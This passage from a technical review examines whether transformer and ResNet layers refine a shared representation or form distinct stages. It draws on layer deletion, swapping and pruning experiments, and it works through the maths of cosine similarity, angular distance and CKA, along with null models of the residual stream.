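Refinement in this sense therefore requires updates that average to zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of the network's four groups of blocks, the error averaged close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth group, the blocks tended to underestimate the final values.

However, an average update of zero is weak evidence of refinement. Suppose a unit's responses to four images are 1, 1, 0, 0 after one block and 0, 0, 1, 1 after the next. The average update is zero, yet the unit now responds to the opposite images. The shrinking spread is better evidence, though one would expect some shrinkage anyway as fewer updates remain before the end of the group. Greff and colleagues also show one filter at three successive blocks. At the first block, the nine image patches that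 activated it most strongly showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections, which looks like one feature becoming more precise.

Greff and colleagues still expected a hierarchy, with features staying at one level of abstraction within a group of layers and jumping to a higher level between groups, where the activation changes size. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so their account gives no way to locate such jumps in a language model.

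Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement differently, by its effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error that training reduces. For a small update, a first-order approximation gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

If the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h$ is (2, −1) and the update is (−0.1, 0.1), their dot product is −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. The sum of these dot products over successive blocks approximates the total change in loss, so training encourages each block to move the activation against the gradient. Each block then acts like one step of gradient descent on the activation instead of the network's weights.

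In four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the cosine between each block's update and the gradient was negative, and generally more negative in higher blocks. The higher blocks also made smaller changes and mainly corrected borderline cases, where a shift of less than 10 percentage points in probability would change the answer. In two of the networks, however, the lowest blocks changed the activation by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined the network's performance. In the other two, extra convolutional layers between the groups seem to have made these large changes instead. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that ResNets both learn new representations, mainly in the early layers, and refine them.

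Their definition also allows composition, because a block that builds a useful new feature lowers the loss, and its update may therefore point against the gradient. The result shows that the updates are helpful and mostly small. Greff and colleagues' stricter claim, that a unit keeps representing the same feature, needs separate evidence.

### The eight paths through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the update rule for a network of three blocks:

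$$h_3 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big) + F_3\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))\big)$$

At each block, data can go through the computation or around it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. They are easiest to see if each $F$ is a matrix, because the formula then multiplies out into eight terms:

$$h_3 = h_0 + F_1h_0 + F_2h_0 + F_3h_0 + F_2F_1h_0 + F_3F_1h_0 + F_3F_2h_0 + F_3F_2F_1h_0$$

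One path avoids every block, three go through a single block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Real blocks are non-linear, so $F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))$ does not split into the sum of $F_2(h_0)$ and $F_2(F_1(h_0))$. The eight paths therefore describe how the blocks are connected, but the output is not a sum of eight separate contributions.

Deleting block 2 removes the four paths that go through it and leaves the other four. A plain network has only one path, which goes through every layer. Veit and colleagues compared the two designs on CIFAR-10. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from a 54-block ResNet made no noticeable difference, except where the activation changes size. The ResNet's error rose gradually as they deleted or shuffled more blocks. With ten blocks missing, it was around 20%, compared with about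 6% for the full network.

Deletion mainly affects long paths. If a network has $n$ blocks and a researcher deletes $d$ of them, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

If ten of a network's 54 blocks are deleted, 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks survive, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27. Veit and colleagues found that short paths matter most in training. The gradient became weaker with each block it passed through, and almost all of it came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which makes such short paths typical, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

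This is evidence against a single chain of 54 levels, each dependent on the last. Much shorter chains could still compose simple features into complex ones, since AlexNet recognises objects with only eight layers.

### Removing and rearranging a transformer's layers

A transformer's layers add to the residual stream in the same way, and deleting them gives similar results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the first layer was crucial, but removing any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions.

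Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this more widely. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbours, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text and no retraining. The models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. In some models, swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less damage than deleting one layer.

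Swapping can be harmless even if two layers do completely different things. In the normal order, layers $a$ and $b$ produce

$$h + F_a(h) + F_b\big(h + F_a(h)\big)$$

and in the reverse order

$$h + F_b(h) + F_a\big(h + F_b(h)\big)$$

If neither layer's update depends on what the other adds, both expressions reduce to $h + F_a(h) + F_b(h)$. This can happen even when the layers compute different features, for example if layer $a$ marks plural nouns and layer $b$ marks dates. A harmless swap therefore shows that the layers are nearly independent, but not that they share any features.

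Lad and colleagues compared what each layer of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL added to the residual stream before and after swapping it with a neighbour. In roughly the first half of the network, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output more like that of the layer it replaced than its own usual output. This fits refinement, because the correction depends more on the current state of the stream than on which layer makes it. In the second half, each MLP kept producing its usual output after the move, and that output was almost perpendicular to those of its neighbours. These layers seem to make separate contributions, yet swapping them did little harm to the models' performance. In the same half, the attention outputs of neighbouring layers became similar in GPT-2 XL but nearly perpendicular in Pythia.

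The team also measured attention, individual neurons and the logit lens across 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages:

| Stage | Approximate position | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first few layers | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | attention concentrates on nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
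| Feature engineering | up to about halfway | build features that depend on context | probes for a word's meaning in context improve, while the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | from about halfway | turn features into candidate next tokens | predictions become more certain; neurons that promote specific tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | roughly the last tenth | remove unlikely candidates | neurons that suppress specific tokens outnumber those that promote them; MLP outputs grow larger |

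Lad and colleagues identified promoting and suppressing neurons by applying the unembedding matrix to each neuron's output weights, much as Geva and colleagues did with value vectors. A promoting neuron strongly raises a few scores and hardly changes the rest, while a suppressing neuron lowers a few. Promoting neurons were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85.

The boundary around the midpoint is the best supported, because several measures change there, including the similarity between a moved layer and its neighbours. The start of the last stage is less clear, since it depends mainly on a gradual change in the balance between two kinds of neuron. Lad and colleagues describe all the boundaries as approximate and say that several stages may occur within one layer. The stages are also averages over many tokens, so individual tokens may follow a different course.

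### One shared code, different operations

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered long runs of layers at once. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. Most of their tests used Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). The benchmarks included science questions, common sense and grade-school mathematics. They left Llama's weights unchanged but fine-tuned BERT in the usual way for its benchmarks, which gave it a chance to adapt.

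They changed the middle layers in six ways, listed here from least to most damaging overall:

1. Run the layers side by side on the same input, average their outputs, and repeat this three times.
2. Run them in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them side by side once and average their outputs.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace each one with a copy of the centre layer.

Performance declined gradually under the first five changes but quickly fell to chance under the sixth. Reversing the layers worked better than removing them, so they still contributed usefully when they received activations from the wrong part of the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different operations but share a representation space, so one layer can use another's output.

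Replacing layers with copies of a single layer provides the most direct evidence that the layers are not duplicates, but some of the damage may come from the repetition rather than from the loss of the other layers. Applying one layer many times keeps adding similar content to the stream, and Sun and colleagues found that this pushed the activations away from their normal range. In a milder test, Lad and colleagues kept all the layers and repeated a run of five once. In the second half of the network, this made the predictions more certain, and repeating layers about 80 to 90% of the way through the network improved some benchmark scores.

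The benefit of looping is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers add their part only once others have added theirs, just as a painter of wheels needs to see a car first. But averaging also weakens each update. If $M$ layers run side by side on $h$, the average of their outputs is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(h + F_i(h)\big) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}F_i(h)$$

so each update counts for only $1/M$ of its normal size. Repeating the step about $M$ times would restore the total. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers, which is what this simpler explanation predicts too.

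Nearly all the changes reduced performance most on mathematics and reasoning. In one problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, the model, with some of its middle layers running in parallel, set up the right sums but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Such calculations may depend on one layer using another's result, as composition predicts, while common-sense questions seem to depend on this less.

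Sun and colleagues repeated their main tests on two other models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. In both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the middle layers shared a space, but the first few layers and the last one or two had activations unlike those in the middle. The middle layers showed no obvious break, although Lad and colleagues placed a boundary there.

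### What the second half of Llama 3.1 does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers. They also report results for other Llama models and the Qwen 3 family.

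They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the stream it is added to:

$$\frac{\lVert a_\ell + m_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, and $h_\ell$ is the stream before the layer. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

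Some decline in the relative size of updates is likely in any transformer of this design. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream, and we ignore the embedding, the stream has length $\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ layers. The next update's relative size is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 after four layers, 0.25 after 16 and 0.125 after 64. This decline is smooth, so it does not explain a sudden drop in the middle of the network. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reviews research that attributes part of the weak contribution of deep layers to normalisation, which keeps a layer's output about the same size however large the stream becomes. The paper adds that a smaller contribution does not mean the layers have stopped computing anything useful.

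The direction of the updates changed at the same point. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine between each update and the existing stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer is writing something new, a negative value suggests that it is erasing existing content, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening that content. The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch after that, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive around the middle. They acknowledge that the measure can miss new features if a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones.

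They then skipped each layer in turn and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}$$

The bars mark activations from the run with a skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later updates, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less. Yet layers in the second half were about as important for the model's output as those in the first. The second-half layers seem to correct the prediction largely independently of one another, as the perpendicular MLP outputs in Lad and colleagues' smaller models also suggest.

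In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now made almost no difference, except for a few layers near the top. The logit lens predictions also began to move towards the final prediction at about the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on earlier results, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

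### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by composing intermediate results, a problem with more steps should need more layers, because each step depends on the previous one. Csordás and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of steps, and MATH, whose problems are graded by difficulty. They measured each layer's importance by its effect on later tokens, then calculated a depth score using Tenney and colleagues' formula for the expected layer, with importances in place of gains. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the number of steps or the difficulty. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced a token's activation at a given layer with an average, uninformative one. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those for later steps did not stay important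 for more layers than those for earlier steps.

Like the expected layer, this average can hide differences in how importance is spread across layers. A model that relied more on both early and late layers for hard problems could still get the same score. The result also concerns whether depth increases with difficulty, so it does not rule out composition over a few layers. In Anthropic's Jacobian-lens experiments on Claude, for example, swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which looks like two steps in sequence.

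Later results are more mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examines GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes after fine-tuning on a relational reasoning task. When fine-tuning preserved their general language ability, the models did not reach plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems, though they used more of their early layers to combine information. When fine-tuning was less constrained, they reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems and used more layers overall to combine information. Transformers can therefore learn to vary the depth they use, but this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on one task.

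When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, all the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike Llama. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers several times, and in models that were not also trained to predict the questions. Leaving out that part of the training also raised MoEUT's accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems from 36% to 63%, and a standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. The fixed depth they saw in Llama may therefore come partly from training on general text, although they examined depth in the small models on only four examples.

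How a prediction develops across layers also depends on the kind of answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that models needed more layers to predict the first token of a multi-token fact than to predict the rest. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the available options in the first half of the network and selected an answer in the second. Gupta and colleagues call the general pattern "Guess-then-Refine", because the top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers revise. This is a looser sense of refinement than Greff and colleagues', because the layers that replace a guess of "the" with "Paris" improve the prediction but may need to build new features to do it.

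### Does a deeper model do the same things in smaller steps?

To compare a shallow model with a deep one, Csordás and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which split text into the same tokens. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the large model's activation from the small model's, and measured the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_\ell - f(h^{1.5B}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_\ell\rVert}$$

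The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If so, each of its layers does a smaller part of the computation, and a group covering a given share would contain more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that larger models make effective use of about the same share of their layers as smaller ones, which supports this view.

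But the best-matching layer is not necessarily a good match. The linear maps leave some of the large model's activation unexplained, and any computation unique to that model could be in this remainder. The experiment also compares only two models from one family. It is good evidence for comparing models by relative depth, but weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new.

Models trained on proteins, like those trained on text, can use their layers unevenly. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports layer-skipping and other tests on 26 versions of protein models. In most of them, a subset of layers did much of the useful computation, and the rest made small refinements. Some of the models predict sequences in order, while others fill in hidden parts or remove noise, so next-token prediction cannot be the only cause of this pattern.

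### Where a group of layers would have to end

There is strong evidence for analysing the first and last layers of a language model separately from the middle ones. The first layer was essential in every study of transformers that deleted it, and the activations in Llama 2's first few layers and last one or two differ from those in between. Grouping layer 1 with layer 10 would therefore combine parts of the network that are not interchangeable.

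It is less clear whether a group can include layers from both sides of the midpoint. Sun and colleagues found no break there when they tested whether layers can use one another's activations. Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues did find one, but they looked at what the layers' updates do. Two layers on opposite sides of the midpoint could represent plural nouns along the same direction, with the lower layer using it to process the sentence's meaning and the upper layer using it to predict the next word. A tool that only describes the contents of the residual stream might work for both layers, but an explanation of what the layers do would need to treat them separately.

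The fact that a model tolerates skipping one layer is also weaker evidence for grouping layers than it may appear. A small update barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so the next layer receives nearly its usual input whatever the skipped layer would have contributed. Skipping, reversing or shuffling a long run of layers is a better test because the differences add up. Llama 2's performance declines gradually under those changes, which is good evidence that its middle layers use broadly the same directions.

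Even when layers share directions, the size of the dictionary a group needs depends on whether features stay in the stream. If layers 10 to 14 only add features, a dictionary that covers layer 14 also contains everything needed for layers 10 to 13. If they also erase features, the shared dictionary must include those present at layer 10 but gone by layer 14. Csordás and colleagues found negative cosines in much of the first half of Llama 3.1, which suggest erasure, and positive ones in the second half, which suggest that existing features grow stronger. A group of the same length might therefore need a larger dictionary in the first half than in the second.

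## Are neighbouring layers alike, and do they form blocks?

Deleting a layer tests whether a model can do without it. To test whether two layers represent their inputs in the same way, researchers compare their activations, usually with cosine similarity, angular distance (computed from cosine similarity) or centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity and CKA can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two layers.

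### Cosine similarity, angular distance and CKA

The cosine similarity of two activations $x$ and $y$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Angular distance turns this number into an angle and divides by half a turn:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(x,y)\big)$$

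For $x = (3, 4)$ and $y = (4, 3)$, the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, the angle is 16.3 degrees, and the angular distance is 0.09. Doubling $y$ to (8, 6) changes none of these, because cosine and angular distance ignore length. Both measures also compare the vectors entry by entry, so they suit layers that share a residual stream.

CKA compares the relations between inputs instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers and networks. Let each row of the matrix $X$ be the activation for one input at the first layer, and each row of $Y$ the activation for the same input at the second. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version of CKA is

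$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is close to 1 if pairs of inputs that are similar at one layer are also similar at the other.

Take four inputs whose activations at the first layer are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the second layer doubles the first number, giving (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The diagonal of $X^\top X$ is then 2, 2, that of $Y^\top Y$ is 8, 2, and that of $Y^\top X$ is 4, 2, with zeros elsewhere. So

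$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2+2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{8^2+2^2}} = 0.86$$

although the cosine is 1 for every input. Now suppose the second layer rotates all four activations by 90 degrees instead. The cosine is 0 for every input, but CKA is 1, because a rotation leaves the relations between inputs unchanged.

CKA is designed to be unaffected by rotations and uniform changes of scale. Two networks with different random starting weights may learn the same features along different directions, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that would still score them as similar. Because rotations don't affect it, CKA cannot show whether one dictionary of directions will work for two layers. Angular distance is more informative for that purpose.

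CKA scores from different studies should also be compared with care, because versions of CKA give different values on the same data, as *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows. The plain estimate is too high when there are few inputs, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with $n$ inputs and $p$ numbers per input, the estimate is about $p/(p+n)$, which is 0.94 for 4,096 numbers and 256 inputs.

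### Removing the most similar block

If the residual stream changes slowly with depth, a model might work without some of its layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this on seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove $n$ layers, they looked for the block whose input and output were closest:

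$$\ell^* = \arg\min_\ell\; d\big(h_\ell,\,h_{\ell+n}\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$. They measured the distance at the last token of each text, deleted layers $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$, and fed the input to the deleted block into the next remaining layer. They sometimes then "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

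The smallest distances were mostly between deeper layers, but blocks that included the final layer had distances at or near the maximum in most models. The Qwen models also had some isolated runs of similar layers near the input.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, accuracy stayed roughly level as layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved accuracy only modestly, though it let the models lose slightly more layers before the drop.

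Healing mattered much more for predicting text than for MMLU. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, but with healing it rose slowly and steadily, even through that point. A model can get worse without its multiple-choice score falling, as long as it still ranks the right option first, so the flat stretch of MMLU scores does not show that the removed layers did nothing.

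Gromov and colleagues also tried a method that ignores similarity and removes the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the pruned models performed badly even when few layers were removed, so angular distance does help to find layers that a model can lose without further training. After healing, the two methods performed almost equally well. A healed model's success is therefore weak evidence that the removed layers were near-duplicates, because the remaining layers may have adapted during healing.

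Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. The score, called Block Influence, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens. They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. With about a quarter of their layers removed, four Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models kept 85–92% of their average score over 13 benchmarks.

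The results behind that average vary widely between tasks. In Llama-2-7B, removing 27% of the layers lowered the MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, the same cut made the model far worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is.

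### What pruning does to reasoning

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy still stayed flat over a range of layer removals. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for producing long answers. Men and colleagues suspected that the failure on summaries came from errors accumulating as a model generates text. Their 13-billion-parameter models lost much less on that task than their smaller ones, so model size also matters.

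The more recent *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports damage after much smaller cuts. Removing just one layer caused sharp drops on GSM8K and a programming test for some layers, although summaries remained largely stable. Which layers mattered most depended on the model family and the task.

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examines how removing layers affects test-time scaling, in which a model gets more computation for each answer, for example to write a longer chain of reasoning. Removing even a few layers could destroy the benefit on reasoning tasks, while performance on knowledge tasks remained stable. The pruned models fell into loops and reconsidered their answers less often, and small-scale fine-tuning recovered little of what they had lost.

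Cosine similarity can also be a worse guide to which layers to remove than the effect of their removal on accuracy. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares the two methods. With 25% of the layers removed, models fine-tuned afterwards kept about 60% of a normalised score under either method, and random removal was competitive. With 50% removed, the scores were 42.2% for the accuracy-based choice, 31.2% for cosine and 20.5% for random removal. The experiment used test results to decide when to stop fine-tuning, which probably makes all these scores somewhat too high, but the gap between the methods at 50% is large.

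A small angle between two layers' activations can hide an important contribution. The vector that encodes the result of a multiplication, for example, may be short compared with the rest of the residual stream, yet later layers may depend on it. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) adds that each layer learned to work with the output of the layer directly below it, so an activation from further down may be unsuitable even at a small angular distance.

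### Evidence for blocks

Pruning studies measure only how similar layers are. To form blocks, layers must be more similar within a block than across its edge. Researchers usually look for this pattern in a heatmap, a grid that shows the similarity of every pair of layers. A block appears as a bright square along the diagonal.

CKA seemed well suited to the task because it matches corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, this was the layer at the same position 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best of the older measures.

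In a ResNet with 62 layers, layers within the same group were more alike than layers from different groups. The boundaries between groups lay where the activations change size, so they came from the network's design. In a plain network with each layer repeated eight times, more than half of the layers formed a block that resembled the last layer. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving before the halfway point. The layers in the block therefore did little to help classification, and the network was less accurate than a shallower version.

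*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found blocks in very deep or very wide ResNets. Small networks had none when trained on all of CIFAR-10 but developed them when trained on less data, so blocks seem to depend on a network's size relative to its training data. Blocks also appeared in networks without skip connections, so the running sum of layer outputs that these connections create cannot be their only cause. Within a block, the accuracy of linear probes hardly improved from layer to layer. Deleting parts of the middle group of layers, which contained a block, had little effect on accuracy.

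For language, the clearest blocks come from models fine-tuned for one task. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) applied CKA to the classification token to compare layers in three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks. In nearly all the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers formed an early cluster and a late one, with low similarity between them. On one task, ALBERT's clusters covered roughly the first 10 and the last 14 layers.

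Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's neighbouring layers were also very similar, but the similarity faded gradually with distance and there was no sharp edge. Neighbouring layers can therefore be very similar without forming blocks, and it was training on the task that produced the edge. ALBERT also uses the same weights at every layer, so layers don't need different weights for their activations to form two clusters.

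Phang and colleagues also tested whether the late layers were needed by sending activations from lower layers straight to the classifier at the top. With the top four layers removed, RoBERTa classified 95.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 96.1% for the full model. ELECTRA had no clear clusters on most tasks and lost accuracy after the removal of even one or two layers. For these models, the clusters agreed with the results of this independent test. The clusters may reflect that the answer is already determined and the remaining layers only carry it to the output.

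Next-token models provide weaker evidence. *CRaSh* (2023) reports clusters of adjacent layers in OPT-1.3B. Removing layers within a cluster changed the model's intermediate predictions less than removing layers at regular intervals did. This supports the idea that similar layers are easier to remove, but it does not show that the clusters have distinct boundaries.

### How a few inputs can create a block

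CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,(u_i^X\cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Each $u_i$ is a principal component, a pattern of variation across the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance it explains. If one component explains nearly all the variance at both layers, CKA depends almost entirely on whether those two components match. Nguyen and colleagues found such a component in their 2020 study. The same component was present in all the layers of a block, and removing it made the block nearly disappear from the heatmap.

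Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, later traced the component to a small group of images. These scored orders of magnitude above the median on it, while most images scored low. The dominant images looked alike. In one copy of a 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and in another copy, with different starting weights, they had white ones. A plain blue image produced even longer activation vectors in the first copy than the photographs did.

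When the researchers left the 10% most dominant images out of the CKA calculation, the block vanished in all three copies they examined, although the networks themselves had not changed. In one copy, leaving out 1% was enough. The block in the heatmap showed that many layers react strongly to the same few images, but it is a poor guide to what those layers represent for most inputs. Varying the colours of the training images also reduced the blocks. The earlier finding that some layers within a block can be removed with little loss of accuracy still stands.

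The problem extends beyond ResNets. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes work by Davari and colleagues showing that moving a single example can reduce the CKA score of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. They also showed that a network's CKA scores can be changed at will with hardly any effect on what the network does.

A calculation shows how one input can have this much influence. Suppose two layers represent 1,000 inputs identically, with activations of equal length spread evenly over ten dimensions. If one input's activation moves very far away at the second layer only, CKA falls from 1 to about $\sqrt{10}/1000$, or 0.003, although the other 999 inputs still match perfectly. One input can also make CKA too high, which is more relevant to blocks. If the two layers are unrelated, CKA is about 0.01, but making one input's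 activation 30 times as long as the others at both layers raises it to about 0.74.

Noise can also hide a real similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA.

Cosine similarity has a related weakness, in that a few very large coordinates can dominate it. A few unusual inputs cannot dominate the average, because the similarity is computed for each input separately and then averaged over thousands of texts. Suppose two activations both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 30. The cosine is 10,000/10,900, or 0.92, and the angular distance is 0.13. Without the large coordinate, the angular distance would be 0.5. The large coordinate does not affect CKA if its value is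 the same for every input, because CKA subtracts the mean, but it can dominate CKA if it varies a lot between inputs.

### A network with no stages

Even accurate measurements need a baseline. One is a null model in which every layer adds a vector perpendicular to everything already in the residual stream, with length $r$ times the stream's current length. Its layers have no stages and do not become more abstract. Perpendicular vectors are a natural way to model unrelated updates, because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

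By Pythagoras's theorem, each layer multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. All later additions are perpendicular to the activation at layer $\ell$, so its dot product with any later activation stays at $\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2$. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine after $k$ layers:

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+k}) = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+k}\rVert} = (1+r^2)^{-k/2}$$

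For $r = 0.3$, the values are:

| Layers apart | Cosine similarity | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.422 | 0.361 |

Neighbouring layers are very similar, and similarity falls with distance, as in ALBERT before fine-tuning. If a clustering program divides 12 such layers into three groups to minimise the largest distance within any group, the groups will be layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The largest distance within each is 0.158. The layers do not differ in function, even though the groups would be easy to describe as early, middle and late stages.

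CKA has a similar baseline. *AttnDiff* (2026) shows that if an update changes the matrix of similarities between inputs by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its size, CKA drops by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. A 10% change leaves it at 0.98 or higher. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) also finds that small changes affect CKA only at second order. Neighbouring layers will therefore score close to 1 when the update between them is small, whatever they compute.

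A second null model, the stream of equal, perpendicular updates described earlier, can produce groups with different numbers of layers. In this model, the stream's length grows with the square root of depth. Men and colleagues show that the stream grows at about this rate in an untrained transformer of the usual design. In the null model, the cosine between layer $a$ and a later layer $b$ is $\sqrt{a/b}$. The angular distance is then 0.25 between layers 2 and 4, but only 0.10 between layers 20 and 22. The greater similarity that Gromov and colleagues found among deep layers is therefore partly to be expected from the growth of the stream.

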